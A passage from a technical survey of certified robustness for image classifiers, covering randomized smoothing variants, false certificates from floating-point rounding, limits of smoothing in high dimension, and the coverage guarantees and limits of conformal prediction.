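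Cohen and colleagues reported 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1, 19% at radius 2 and 12% at radius 3. No other certified method had then worked on full-size ImageNet images. Their accuracy without any attack fell from 67% at the noise level best for radius 0.5 to 44% at the one best for radius 3. (Their summary lists $\sigma = 0.5$ for radius 2, which must be a slip, as 100,000 copies cannot certify more than 1.9 at that noise level.)

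### Removing the noise before classifying

The largest improvement since then came from removing noise from the image before classifying it. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) put a specially trained denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies, because the denoiser and classifier together serve as the base classifier $f$. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues replaced the special denoiser with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise. They used an existing diffusion model with 552 million parameters and an existing classifier with 305 million, without training either further. At radius 0.5 they reached 71.1% certified accuracy, against 33% for the original denoisers. Part of the gain may come from the classifier's training data, which went beyond the ImageNet training set.

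Image generators normally remove noise in many small steps, but Carlini and colleagues ran the diffusion model only once per noisy copy. One pass gives a blurry but mostly faithful image. The usual many-step process adds sharp details that were not in the original, which often lead the classifier to a different label. Training the denoiser on many noise levels also helped. On CIFAR-10 images with $\sigma = 0.5$, accuracy was 60.1% with a denoiser trained only at that noise level and 72.3% with a standard diffusion model.

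They used 10,000 noisy copies per ImageNet image, which lowers the ceiling on the radius to about $3.2\sigma$. As a result, certified accuracy with $\sigma = 0.25$ is zero at radius 1, and with $\sigma = 0.5$ it falls from 38.1% at radius 1.5 to zero at radius 2. They report a running time of 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. One certificate takes about four hours if that is the time for each noisy copy, or about eight minutes if it is the time for a whole batch.

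The best noise level $\sigma$ differs from image to image, but the proof compares two Gaussians of the same width, so $\sigma$ can't vary freely with the input. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that it may vary as long as it stays constant within the certified region. They smooth a smaller network that picks $\sigma$, certify that its choice is stable, and then smooth the classifier with the chosen noise. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two error probabilities add. On CIFAR-10 this took 22.6 seconds per image, against 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

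| Method | Certified accuracy on ImageNet, radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, best $\sigma$ for each radius | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues, best $\sigma$ for each radius | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| Sun and colleagues, denoising with $\sigma = 0.5$ throughout | 64.4% | 52.4% | 0% |
| Sun and colleagues, $\sigma$ chosen for each image | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

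Sun and colleagues emphasise that, at radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, their method beat an earlier one that also chooses the noise for each image. But denoising with a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 did better than both at all three radii. On ImageNet, their method is worth using only for someone who wants one system that can also certify larger radii.

### A faster method with a weaker claim

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) approximate most of the network by a linear function near the input, instead of running the network on noisy copies of it. They use the approximation to work out how noise would spread the final scores, then fit a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of class probabilities, and draw 100,000 samples from it. On ImageNet, the method took 10.8 seconds per image instead of 123.5, with a reported certified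 accuracy of 58.2% at radius 0.5, using a network trained without noise. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobby computer, the time per CIFAR-10 image fell from 691 seconds to 1.4 for one network.

These numbers are not comparable with the ones in the table, because the confidence level covers only the draws from the fitted distribution. More draws tighten the bound on the fitted distribution's answer but don't bring that answer closer to the network's. Lin and colleagues bound the error of the Dirichlet step, but their bound contains an unspecified constant, assumes that the scores vary little, and leaves out the error of the linear approximation.

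The paper's own results suggest that the error is large. Sampling networks trained without noise certified the correct class for only 0.4% of ImageNet images, even at radius zero. The paper reports 67.0% at radius zero for its own method, also on a network trained without noise. If both figures describe the same network, almost all of the method's certificates are false as claims about that network's smoothed classifier. On CIFAR-10, the figures are 8.4% and 85.4%. Until someone checks the fitted probabilities against real noisy runs, the method is better described as a fast approximation. The paper's comparison also omits denoising with a diffusion model, which has a higher certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and samples the real network.

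### Text and images together

The Gaussian theorem covers numerical inputs, but many systems also take text. For text, the noise might hide or replace words at random, and a similar worst-case argument gives the number of words an attacker can change without changing the prediction. A system that takes both kinds of input needs a joint certificate, because separate certificates don't cover an attacker who changes both at once.

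Suppose a filter flags harmful posts, each made of a picture and a caption. The text noise hides every word with probability 0.9, and the filter flags 95% of the noisy copies of one post. Changing one word makes no difference to copies in which that word is hidden, so it lowers the share by at most 10 points, to 85%. Changing only the picture cannot bring the share down to one half unless the change is longer than $1.64\sigma$. Someone who changes both can do more. The joint theorem in Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, puts the worst-case share after a picture change of length $r$ at

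$$0.9\;\Phi\!\left(1.59 - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

which reaches one half at $1.45\sigma$. A picture change of $1.5\sigma$ and one new word are each within their own certificate, but together they could remove the flag.

The proof has the same structure as Cohen and colleagues'. The worst classifier still accepts the noisy inputs with the lowest ratio of likelihood under attack to likelihood without it, but the ratio now combines the text and the picture. With text alone, many noisy inputs have the same ratio, so the classifier may have to accept only some of the inputs at the threshold. The Gaussian noise on the picture removes these ties, so a one-dimensional search finds the threshold. The method then takes the minimum over all allowed changes to the text.

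A filter can also flag a post whenever the share of noisy copies flagged exceeds a threshold $\tau$ below one half, and the radius for picture changes becomes $\sigma(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau))$. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, lowering $\tau$ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the radius from 1.16 to 1.80, but the filter then also flags every harmless post that has more than 10% of its noisy copies flagged. Delattre and colleagues tested their certificate on memes whose picture and text are each harmless alone but harmful together. A method adapted from earlier work, which smooths by keeping random parts of the picture and text, could not certify any of them.

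### False certificates from rounding

Like many of the verifiers in the first section, the theorem assumes exact real numbers. For those verifiers, rounding mostly matters very close to a boundary, but *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2023) shows that rounding can make a smoothing certificate badly wrong.

When a computer adds noise to a number, it rounds the result, and the possible results depend on the starting number, so a classifier can use a noisy value to guess which input it came from. In one example, the classifier takes a single number $x$, subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and returns class 1 if the result is exactly $x$. Noisy copies of 210/255 essentially always pass this check, while noisy copies of 0 pass only 46% of the time. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 100,000 noisy copies, the standard procedure certifies class 1 within 1.26 of 210/255,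 even using a looser bound than Clopper-Pearson. This certificate is wrong, because the smoothed classifier returns class 0 at the point 0, which is only 0.82 away.

The proof fails because it relies on the noise around two nearby inputs overlapping, and in rounded arithmetic that overlap almost disappears when the inputs have many dimensions. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, Voráček and Hein find a second image, differing by at most 2/255 in each value, such that a noisy copy of the first has at most about a 2 in 10 million chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the second. They use this to construct a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, each of which has an adversarial example within distance 1. Ordinary linear layers and ReLU units can implement its main component.

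Voráček and Hein found no substantial errors in the certificates of the ordinary networks they tested, so the rounding exploit mainly matters when the developer has a reason to cheat. They compare it to the diesel scandal, in which cars detected the emissions test and behaved differently during it. A company that knew the regulator's test images could add the trick to its classifier and use its normal network for all other images. A program that returns one class for its first million calls and another afterwards would also receive a false certificate, even without rounding errors, because the theorem assumes that each answer is independent of the earlier ones.

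Their fix is to round the noisy image to a fixed grid of brightness levels before the network sees it. The program draws the rounded values directly instead of adding noise to the image, using random integers and probabilities calculated precisely enough to bound the remaining error. The procedure is equivalent to smoothing a network that rounds its own input, so the theorem applies. In the example above, the certified radius drops to 0.6, which is less than the distance to 0. For one CIFAR-10 network, the old and new procedures gave certified accuracies within 0.4 percentage points of each other.

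If the program reuses one set of noise for all the images, the repaired procedure takes 8.67 seconds per ImageNet image with 10,000 copies, compared with 8.65 before the repair. Drawing new noise for each image takes 129 seconds. Reuse leaves each certificate's error probability unchanged, but one unlucky set of noise could produce false certificates for many images at once. The developer must also not know the noise in advance, since a network built around a known set of 10,000 noise patterns could answer correctly only on those patterns.

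## What high dimension costs randomized smoothing

The certified radius, $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, does not depend on the number of inputs. A 99% vote gives $2.33\sigma$ both for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and for a 224 by 224 colour photograph with 150,528. But the same radius allows a smaller change to every value when the image has more values. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the radius is 1.16, which covers a change of about 5/255 to every value of the CIFAR-10 image but only 0.76/255, less than one brightness level, to every value of the photograph.

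### Larger pictures tolerate more noise

Cohen and colleagues argue that a larger image can take more noise before its content disappears. Suppose a network classifies 112 by 112 images with noise $\sigma$. To handle 224 by 224 images, we can first average every 2 by 2 block. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so noise $2\sigma$ on the large image becomes noise $\sigma$ at the network's input. The vote is the same and the radius doubles. The large image has four times as many values, so an equal change to every value is also twice as long, and the change allowed per value stays the same. If $\sigma$ can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values, high dimension does not reduce the change allowed per value.

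This only works if the larger image is the same picture sampled more finely. It fails for a scanned page with small print, or for 150,528 separate measurements of a machine, because averaging neighbours destroys information. ImageNet seems to be somewhere in between. Averaging 7 by 7 blocks at $\sigma = 1$ would leave a 32 by 32 image with noise of 0.14. Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 83% accurate at $\sigma = 0.12$, but their ImageNet network was only 44% accurate at $\sigma = 1$. The tests aren't directly comparable, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, but telling 1,000 classes apart probably takes finer detail, which noise hides first.

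### A limit on every value

Much of the research on adversarial inputs limits the largest change to any single value instead of the total length of the change. Both are cases of the $\ell_p$ norm,

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The $\ell_p$ norm is Euclidean length when $p = 2$, and as $p$ grows it approaches the largest change to any single value, written $\ell_\infty$. If none of the $d$ input values changes by more than $\epsilon$, the Euclidean length of the change is at most $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. A Euclidean radius $R$ therefore guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $R/\sqrt{d}$. For finite $p$ above 2, the guaranteed radius is $R/d^{1/2-1/p}$.

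A common test allows every value to change by up to 8/255. For the 224 by 224 photograph, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388, so certifying 8/255 takes a Euclidean radius of 12.2. At $\sigma = 0.5$, a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies a radius of 1.9, or 1.25/255 per value. Reaching 12.2 at that noise level would require the share of other answers to be below about $10^{-130}$, and proving that would take about $10^{131}$ unanimous copies. With 100,000 copies, $\sigma$ would have to rise to 3.2, more than three times the distance from black to white.

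The small image needs a radius of only 1.74, which is possible to certify with 100,000 noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.5$. But Cohen and colleagues could certify at most 14% of CIFAR-10 test images, even at the smaller radius of 1.5.

### Other kinds of noise

Gaussian noise might simply be the wrong choice for an $\ell_\infty$ limit. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider any noise that is independent for each value and follows the same symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_1 \ge 1/2$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of the top two classes at one input. They prove that the largest $\ell_p$ radius that holds for every classifier with those probabilities is at most

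$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2}\;d^{\frac12-\frac1p}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_2}}\right).$$

For $p > 2$, this bound shrinks with dimension at the same rate as the converted Gaussian radius. The proof uses a classifier that sums the input values. Changing each value by $\epsilon$ moves the sum by $\epsilon d$, while the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so a change of a few multiples of $\sigma/\sqrt{d}$ per value is enough to flip the prediction. Changing the shape of the noise distribution hardly helps, because a sum of many independent values is close to normal.

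For the photograph, with two classes, $\sigma = 0.5$ and a 99% vote, the limit is 2.3/255, about three times what Gaussian noise certifies. This limit is loose for more lopsided votes, reaching 28/255 at the vote share that 100,000 unanimous copies establish. A tighter bound by Kumar and colleagues, for a family that includes Gaussian and Laplace noise, gives 4.1/255 at that share. Uniform noise is much worse. At $\sigma = 0.5$, even the Euclidean radius it certifies on the photograph is below 0.005, however lopsided the vote.

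Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any noise distribution at all, including noise that is correlated between pixels. They require it to work for every base classifier. Whenever the top class leads by more than a margin $\delta$, no change of up to $\epsilon$ per value may alter the answer. They prove that the noise on at least 99% of the values must then have a variance of at least a constant times

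$$\epsilon^2 d\,\frac{1-\delta}{\delta^2}.$$

A base classifier could exploit any detectable difference between the noise around an input and the noise around a changed input, so the noise has to hide every allowed change. These include changes that move every value by $\epsilon$ and therefore have length $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. At least $d/2$ of them are mutually orthogonal, and the noise has to be spread widely along each one. Adding these spreads by Pythagoras' theorem shows that the average variance per value must grow in proportion to $d$.

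The constant in the proof is small. For the photograph, with $\epsilon = 8/255$ and a margin of 0.5 (a vote of 75% to 25%), the theorem requires an average noise level of about 0.61 per value, whereas Gaussian noise needs $\sigma = 18$. So the theorem proves that the noise must keep growing with dimension, but not that 8/255 is out of reach at this size. Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise will eventually drown out the useful information, since pixel values have a fixed range. That is true of each pixel taken separately, but if the extra pixels only repeat their neighbours, averaging removes the extra noise. The conclusion is therefore strongest for inputs whose values each carry separate information.

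### More noise, less accuracy

The table shows how raising $\sigma$ affected Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet networks. The last two columns give the most that 100,000 copies can certify.

| $\sigma$ | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy, radius 0.5 | Certified accuracy, radius 1 | Largest radius | Largest change per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0.95 | 0.6/255 |
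| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 1.9 | 1.25/255 |
| 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 3.8 | 2.5/255 |

With each increase in noise, the network can certify a few images at a larger radius but can no longer certify some that it could at a small radius. At $\sigma = 1$, a noisy photograph is about as far from the original as an all-black image is from an all-white one, and the largest certified radius is 1% of that distance.

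Noisy images like these have almost no overlap with ordinary ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained a separate network for each noise level. In their tests, training with less noise than the certificate uses did more harm than training with more.

Removing the noise first brings the inputs closer to ordinary images, but it has a limit too. Saremi and Srivastava work through a simple case in which the data are Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma_0$ around zero. The best estimate of the original is the noisy input multiplied by

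$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+(\sigma/\sigma_0)^2}.$$

This shrinks both the noise and the image by the same factor, $\beta$. If $\sigma_0 = 0.25$, $\beta$ is 1/2 at $\sigma = 0.25$, 1/17 at $\sigma = 1$ and 1/165 at $\sigma = 3.2$. At $\sigma = 3.2$, every image comes out nearly the same. Real denoisers do much better because neighbouring pixels in photographs are related, but with enough noise they too can only return something close to an average image.

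### Using more than one vote

Kumar and colleagues' limits apply to certificates that use only the class probabilities at one input under one noise distribution. The network may be far more stable than those probabilities can show.

Cohen and colleagues give an extreme example with a one-dimensional input and $\sigma = 1$. Suppose the base classifier returns class B between −0.61 and 0.61 and class A everywhere else. At zero, class A gets 54% of the vote, so the certified radius is 0.1. But moving away from zero in either direction only increases class A's share, so the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere and its true robust radius is infinite.

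Wider noise would reveal this, because it also increases class A's share. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test, using noise spread uniformly over a ball. If the single-noise certificate is the best possible at some input, the winning class's share must fall as the ball grows. On three CIFAR-10 models, the share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images, so the certificates for those images were too small. The shortfall can be severe in high dimension. For a decision boundary shaped like a narrow cone, the certificate's lower bound on the vote can approach zero as the dimension grows, even though the class would still win comfortably.

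Ettedgui and colleagues prove that measuring the base classifier under enough different noise distributions can bring the certificate as close as desired to the true worst case. The extra distributions aren't used for prediction, so accuracy on unattacked inputs doesn't change. But their proof covers the space with a grid of small cubes and measures the classifier's outputs in each, so the number of distributions grows exponentially with dimension. Even two cubes per axis would make about $10^{925}$ cubes for a CIFAR-10 image, which amounts to exhaustive verification. Far fewer distributions are needed if the shape of the decision boundary is known in advance, but for a real network someone would first have to establish that shape.

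In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) add only one extra distribution. Under assumptions they call mild, they prove that the certified Euclidean radius can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, which would cancel the loss in the conversion to $\ell_\infty$. The assumptions have to exclude linear classifiers, because a linear classifier with a 99% vote changes its answer at a distance of $2.33\sigma$. The gain therefore depends on the network, and each certificate requires a second round of sampling and an optimisation that allows for the sampling error.

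### Splitting the image

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, divide each image into two smaller ones by taking opposite diagonals of every 2 by 2 block. (Their method shares only its name with the one by Sun and colleagues, which chooses the noise level for each image.) A separate classifier votes on noisy copies of each half, and the system returns the class with the largest combined share. If the winning class has shares $p^l$ and $p^r$, the certified radius is

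$$R = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2}}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p^l)+\Phi^{-1}(p^r)\Big).$$

When the two shares are equal, this is $\sqrt{2}$ times the ordinary radius. The attacker has to change both halves enough to overturn the combined vote, and the smallest such change is divided equally between them. For the photograph at $\sigma = 0.5$, the largest certifiable change per value rises from 1.25/255 to 1.8/255.

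Ordinary smoothing could in principle match this if neighbouring pixels were identical. A base classifier that averages each pair of neighbours could then take $\sqrt{2}$ times as much noise for the same vote, and so reach the same radius. In practice, splitting still did better. With a diffusion model removing the noise, it raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 46.2% to 53.4% at radius 0.5 and from 31.2% to 41.0% at radius 1. The gains were smaller for networks trained on noisy images, at 3.6 points for radius 0.5 and 0.4 points for radius 1, on a test of 500 images.

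The method needs two classifiers, each of which receives only half the pixels. At $\sigma = 0.5$, accuracy without an attack fell from 57.2% to 54.0% on ImageNet, and from 64.3% to 55.3% on CIFAR-10 with one training method. Using less noise avoids this loss but removes the gain in radius.

For Gaussian noise, the bound that Xia and colleagues cite limits the Euclidean radius to about $5\sigma$ in any dimension. The bound contains a factor of $1/\sqrt{d}$, but it also contains the length of the noise, which grows as $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so the dependence on $d$ cancels. They nonetheless present splitting as a remedy for a radius that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$.

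### Ignoring directions the data don't use

Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, use the fact that images vary much more in some directions than in others. For CIFAR-10, they keep the 450 directions, out of 3,072, in which the training data varies most (the top principal components). The system discards the rest of each input, adds noise to the 450 remaining numbers, and classifies the reconstructed image. The certified region is a cylinder instead of a ball, because it includes every change whose kept part is shorter than the radius, however large the discarded part is.

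The median certified region has a volume of about $10^{-3175}$, compared with $10^{-4377}$ for ordinary smoothing. This gain of 1,202 orders of magnitude is equivalent to stretching the ball by a factor of only about 2.5 in each of the 3,072 directions. Accuracy fell from 87.8% to 85.8%. Pfrommer and colleagues could not calculate volumes for ImageNet because the optimisation did not fit in memory, but it is still easy to check whether a particular change is covered.

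Ordinary networks are vulnerable in the discarded directions. Attacks confined to those directions needed a limit per value roughly four times higher to succeed about as often as unrestricted attacks, and the projected classifier is immune to them. Within the kept directions, though, the certified radii are similar to those of ordinary smoothing. The projection would keep overall brightness, which is usually one of the main ways photographs differ. Brightening every value by $\epsilon$ is one of the longest changes that an $\ell_\infty$ limit allows, and the certified radius would have to cover nearly all of its length, so projection would do little to help certify 8/255.

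## What conformal prediction guarantees, and for whom

Randomized smoothing gets harder in high dimension because its certificate has to cover every small change to an input. Conformal prediction does not cover such changes, and its guarantee, for example 90% coverage, does not depend on the number of input values. That number does matter if the 90% must hold for particular kinds of input.

### From scores to a set of answers

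Split conformal prediction, the usual version, keeps the calibration set out of training. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains it with an image classifier that assigns a probability to each class. Let $n$ be the number of calibration examples and $\alpha$ the allowed miss rate, the share of prediction sets that may leave out the right answer.

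1. Choose a nonconformity score $s(x, y)$, a number that is larger when the answer $y$ fits the input $x$ less well. For the classifier, it is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to class $y$.
2. Compute the score of each calibration example with its correct answer.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold $\hat q$. The brackets mean rounding up.
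4. For a new input $x$, return every answer that scores at most $\hat q$:

$$C(x) = \{\,y : s(x,y) \le \hat q\,\}.$$

With 999 calibration examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, the rank is 900. Suppose the 900th smallest score is 0.85. The set for a new photograph then contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. If the network gives 60% to "cat", 25% to "lynx" and 10% to "fox", the set is cat and lynx. If no class reaches 15%, the set is empty, which counts as a miss.

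The same steps work for numerical predictions, with the size of the prediction error as the score. If the 900th smallest error in predicting a patient's blood pressure is 6 mmHg, the method returns the prediction plus or minus 6 mmHg.

### Why the coverage is 90%

Suppose we add the new example's score, computed with its correct answer, to the 999 calibration scores, and suppose no two scores are equal. We don't know the new score yet, but the set contains the correct answer exactly when that score is no larger than the 900th smallest calibration score, or equivalently, when it is among the 900 smallest of all 1,000.

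Under exchangeability, every ordering is equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. Its rank is at most 900 with probability 900/1,000, or 90%. For other values of $n$ and $\alpha$, the same argument gives coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ and less than $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage.

This proof assumes nothing about the network or the distribution of the data, but it requires a score function that does not depend on the calibration examples. If the network had trained on them, their scores would tend to be lower than those of new inputs, and the threshold would be too low. Weighted and online variants relax the exchangeability condition.

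Examples set aside for calibration cannot be used to train the network. Full conformal prediction uses all the examples for both training and calibration, but it must retrain the network for every candidate answer to every new input, which is impractical for a large network.

### One calibration set

The 90% is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new input. An engineer usually calibrates once and keeps the threshold. The coverage with that threshold is fixed but unknown to the engineer, and it depends on which examples were in the calibration set.

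Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, derive how much it varies when the examples are independent draws from one distribution. Replace each score by the share of all inputs that score lower. If there are no ties, the replaced scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the 900th smallest of 999 such numbers. This number follows the Beta(900, 100) distribution, which has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of

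$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.09}{1001}} \approx 0.0095.$$

So 95% of calibration sets give coverage between about 88% and 92%, and nearly half give less than 90%. With 99 calibration examples the range is about 83% to 95%, and with 9,999 it is 89.4% to 90.6%.

An engineer who wants 95% confidence that this particular threshold covers at least 90% of future inputs can set it at a higher-ranked calibration score. With 999 examples, the 915th smallest score is enough. A simpler formula from Vovk's (2012) *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* gives the 939th, which makes the sets larger than necessary. The exact calculation is the same as for the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit, with 84 of the 999 calibration examples counted as failures. Lin and Bansal (2023) use it in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal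 Prediction* to bound how often a learned controller is unsafe.

These results need independent examples, and exchangeability alone is not enough. Suppose someone shuffles a fixed collection of 1,000 examples, calibrates on 999 of them and predicts the last. Every order is equally likely, so the average coverage is 90%. But the 999 calibration examples determine which example is last, so coverage given the calibration set is either 0 or 100%.

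Full conformal prediction can fail in a similar way even with independent examples. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates construct an artificial score for which about one large data set in ten gives prediction sets that never contain the true value. Averaged over data sets, the method still has 90% coverage.

### Coverage within a group

A doctor gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, with 95% coverage averaged over all patients. As Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as the ranges for older patients are right often enough to keep the average at 95%. Patients want ranges that are reliable for people like themselves, and average coverage does not guarantee that.

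Vovk measured a milder version of this with a spam filter, using 999 calibration messages and an allowed miss rate of 5%. The miss rates are averages over eight runs, each with a different random split of the data.

| Messages | One threshold for all | Separate thresholds for email and spam |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.75% | 5.11% |
| Ordinary email | 3.64% | 5.10% |
| Spam | 9.06% | 5.15% |

With separate thresholds, the program decides whether "spam" belongs in the set by comparing that label's score only with the scores of calibration messages that really were spam. The proof by ranks then applies within each class, so the 95% coverage holds among true spam and among true email. The same method works for groups defined by the input, such as age bands or hospitals, but each group needs enough calibration examples of its own. Vovk suggests avoiding groups smaller than about 100, and even at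 that size a group's coverage can easily be several percentage points off target.

Separate thresholds guarantee coverage only for the groups they are set for. With one threshold, Vovk's filter erred on 6.70% of messages with few dollar signs and 2.86% of those with many. Equalising coverage between spam and email doesn't guarantee equal coverage between messages with few dollar signs and messages with many.

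Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately for each group and each set size, and checking the lowest figure. Set size matters because many systems act only when the set contains a single answer. If overall coverage is 90%, half of the sets contain a single answer, and all of the misses fall among those sets, such a system is wrong in 20% of the cases in which it acts.

The choice of score also affects which inputs get poor coverage. The simple score used above gives the smallest sets on average, but it tends to cover hard inputs too rarely and easy ones too often. Adaptive prediction sets instead use a score that adds up the network's probabilities from the most likely class down to the correct one, so the sets grow more on hard inputs.

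### Why no method can cover every input

The strongest reading of "90%" is that, for each possible input, the prediction set contains the correct answer with probability at least 90%. Vovk proves that a method can guarantee this for every distribution only by returning sets that are almost useless. For almost all inputs that have zero probability of occurring again exactly, a classifier's set must contain each class with probability at least 90%, so with 1,000 classes it contains at least 900 on average. When the answer is a number, the set for such an input is infinitely long at least 90% of the time.

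To see why, suppose a method leaves "lynx" out of its sets more than 10% of the time for photographs in some region. Now suppose a second world is identical except that every photograph in that region shows a lynx. If the region is small enough, the calibration set almost certainly contains nothing from it. The method then receives the same data in both worlds and returns the same sets, which miss the right answer too often in the second world. The guarantee has to hold in both worlds, so the method cannot leave out "lynx", or any other class, that often. A program that returns all the classes 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise meets the requirement without using the input.

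The second world is possible only because no assumption rules out an abrupt change in a tiny region. If similar inputs have similar answers, some methods approach 90% coverage for each input as the number of examples grows. That assumption helps less with photographs, because few calibration images are close to a new one.

Barber and colleagues studied the weaker goal of keeping the miss rate at or below $\alpha$ in every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population, without naming the groups in advance. An easy way to reach it is to run the ordinary method at higher coverage. For example, 99.5% coverage keeps the miss rate at or below 5% in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. Even if all the misses fall in one such group, its miss rate is at most 0.5/10, or 5%.

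They prove that no method can do essentially better when the inputs vary continuously. The average length of its intervals is at least

$$\inf_{0 \le c \le 1}\ \frac{1-\alpha}{1-c\alpha}\; L_P(1 - c\,\alpha\delta),$$

where $L_P(t)$ is the shortest average length with coverage $t$ for someone who knows the distribution $P$ exactly. The easy method corresponds to $c = 1$, and smaller values of $c$ to methods that sometimes return an empty set. If prediction errors are normally distributed with the same spread everywhere, protecting every group of at least 10% takes intervals 43% longer than ordinary 95% intervals. Protecting every group of at least 0.1% takes intervals just over twice as long.

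A smaller family of groups can allow smaller prediction sets. Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for each group in the family and give each new input the largest threshold among the groups that contain it. The size of the resulting prediction sets depends on the family's VC dimension, which is the largest number of points from which the groups can pick out every subset. One natural family is the set of all balls, each containing the inputs within some distance of a centre, because a patient cares most about similar patients. With $d$ input values, its VC dimension is $d + 1$.

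For patients described by five measurements, the VC dimension is 6. If the unspecified constant in the theorem is 1, about 4,000 calibration examples are enough for nearly the best possible intervals at $\delta = 0.1$. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 values, the same formula gives hundreds of millions of examples. With fewer than about 75,000 examples of such photographs, no method that works for all exchangeable data can do essentially better than the easy method. Later work, reviewed in *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), relaxes the goal in other ways or adds assumptions about how the scores are distributed.

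### Valid sets that are too large to use

Coverage alone is a poor measure of a network's quality. Even if the scores are random noise, the method still has 90% coverage, because each set contains a random selection of about 90% of the classes. Coverage therefore needs to be reported with the typical set size.

The sets also grow as the allowed miss rate falls, and eventually there are too few calibration examples to set a threshold at all. If the rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ is larger than $n$, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible answer. Lindemann and colleagues give the condition for avoiding this as

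$$n \ge \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha},$$

which is 9 examples for a miss rate of 10%, 999 for one in a thousand, and 999,999 for one in a million.

With 999,999 calibration examples, the threshold is the largest score, so a single wrong label can determine it. If someone labelled a photograph of a truck "cat", and the network gives "cat" a probability of one in a billion, the set for every new photograph will include all classes with at least that probability. More generally, if more than one label in a million is wrong, the sets have to be large enough to contain many of the wrong labels too.

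A million calibration examples also guarantee a miss rate of at most one in a million only on average over calibration sets. The threshold computed from one such set has a 37% chance of missing more often than that. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3 million examples, which is also how many tests without a failure are needed to show a failure probability below one in a million.

### Other kinds of error

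A program that outlines tumours on a scan can miss 5% of a tumour or all of it, and coverage does not distinguish between the two. Conformal risk control, one of the extensions that Angelopoulos and Bates describe, limits the average of a loss such as the share of the tumour missed. Let $\lambda$ be a setting that makes the program mark a larger area as it rises, and let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on calibration scan $i$. The loss lies between 0 and 1 and never increases as $\lambda$ rises. The method chooses the smallest $\lambda$ for which

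$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The expected loss on the next scan is then at most $\alpha$. The extra 1 in the numerator is the worst possible loss on that scan. Let $\lambda^*$ be the smallest setting at which all $n+1$ losses, including the unseen one, average at most $\alpha$. The method uses the worst possible loss in place of the unseen one, so its setting is at least $\lambda^*$ and its loss on the new scan is no larger than at $\lambda^*$. Since $\lambda^*$ does not depend on the order of the scans, under exchangeability each scan has the same expected loss at $\lambda^*$, which is at most $\alpha$.

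Ordinary conformal prediction is the case where the loss is 1 if the set misses the answer and 0 otherwise. With 999 examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, the condition allows at most 99 misses, which again puts the threshold at the 900th smallest score.

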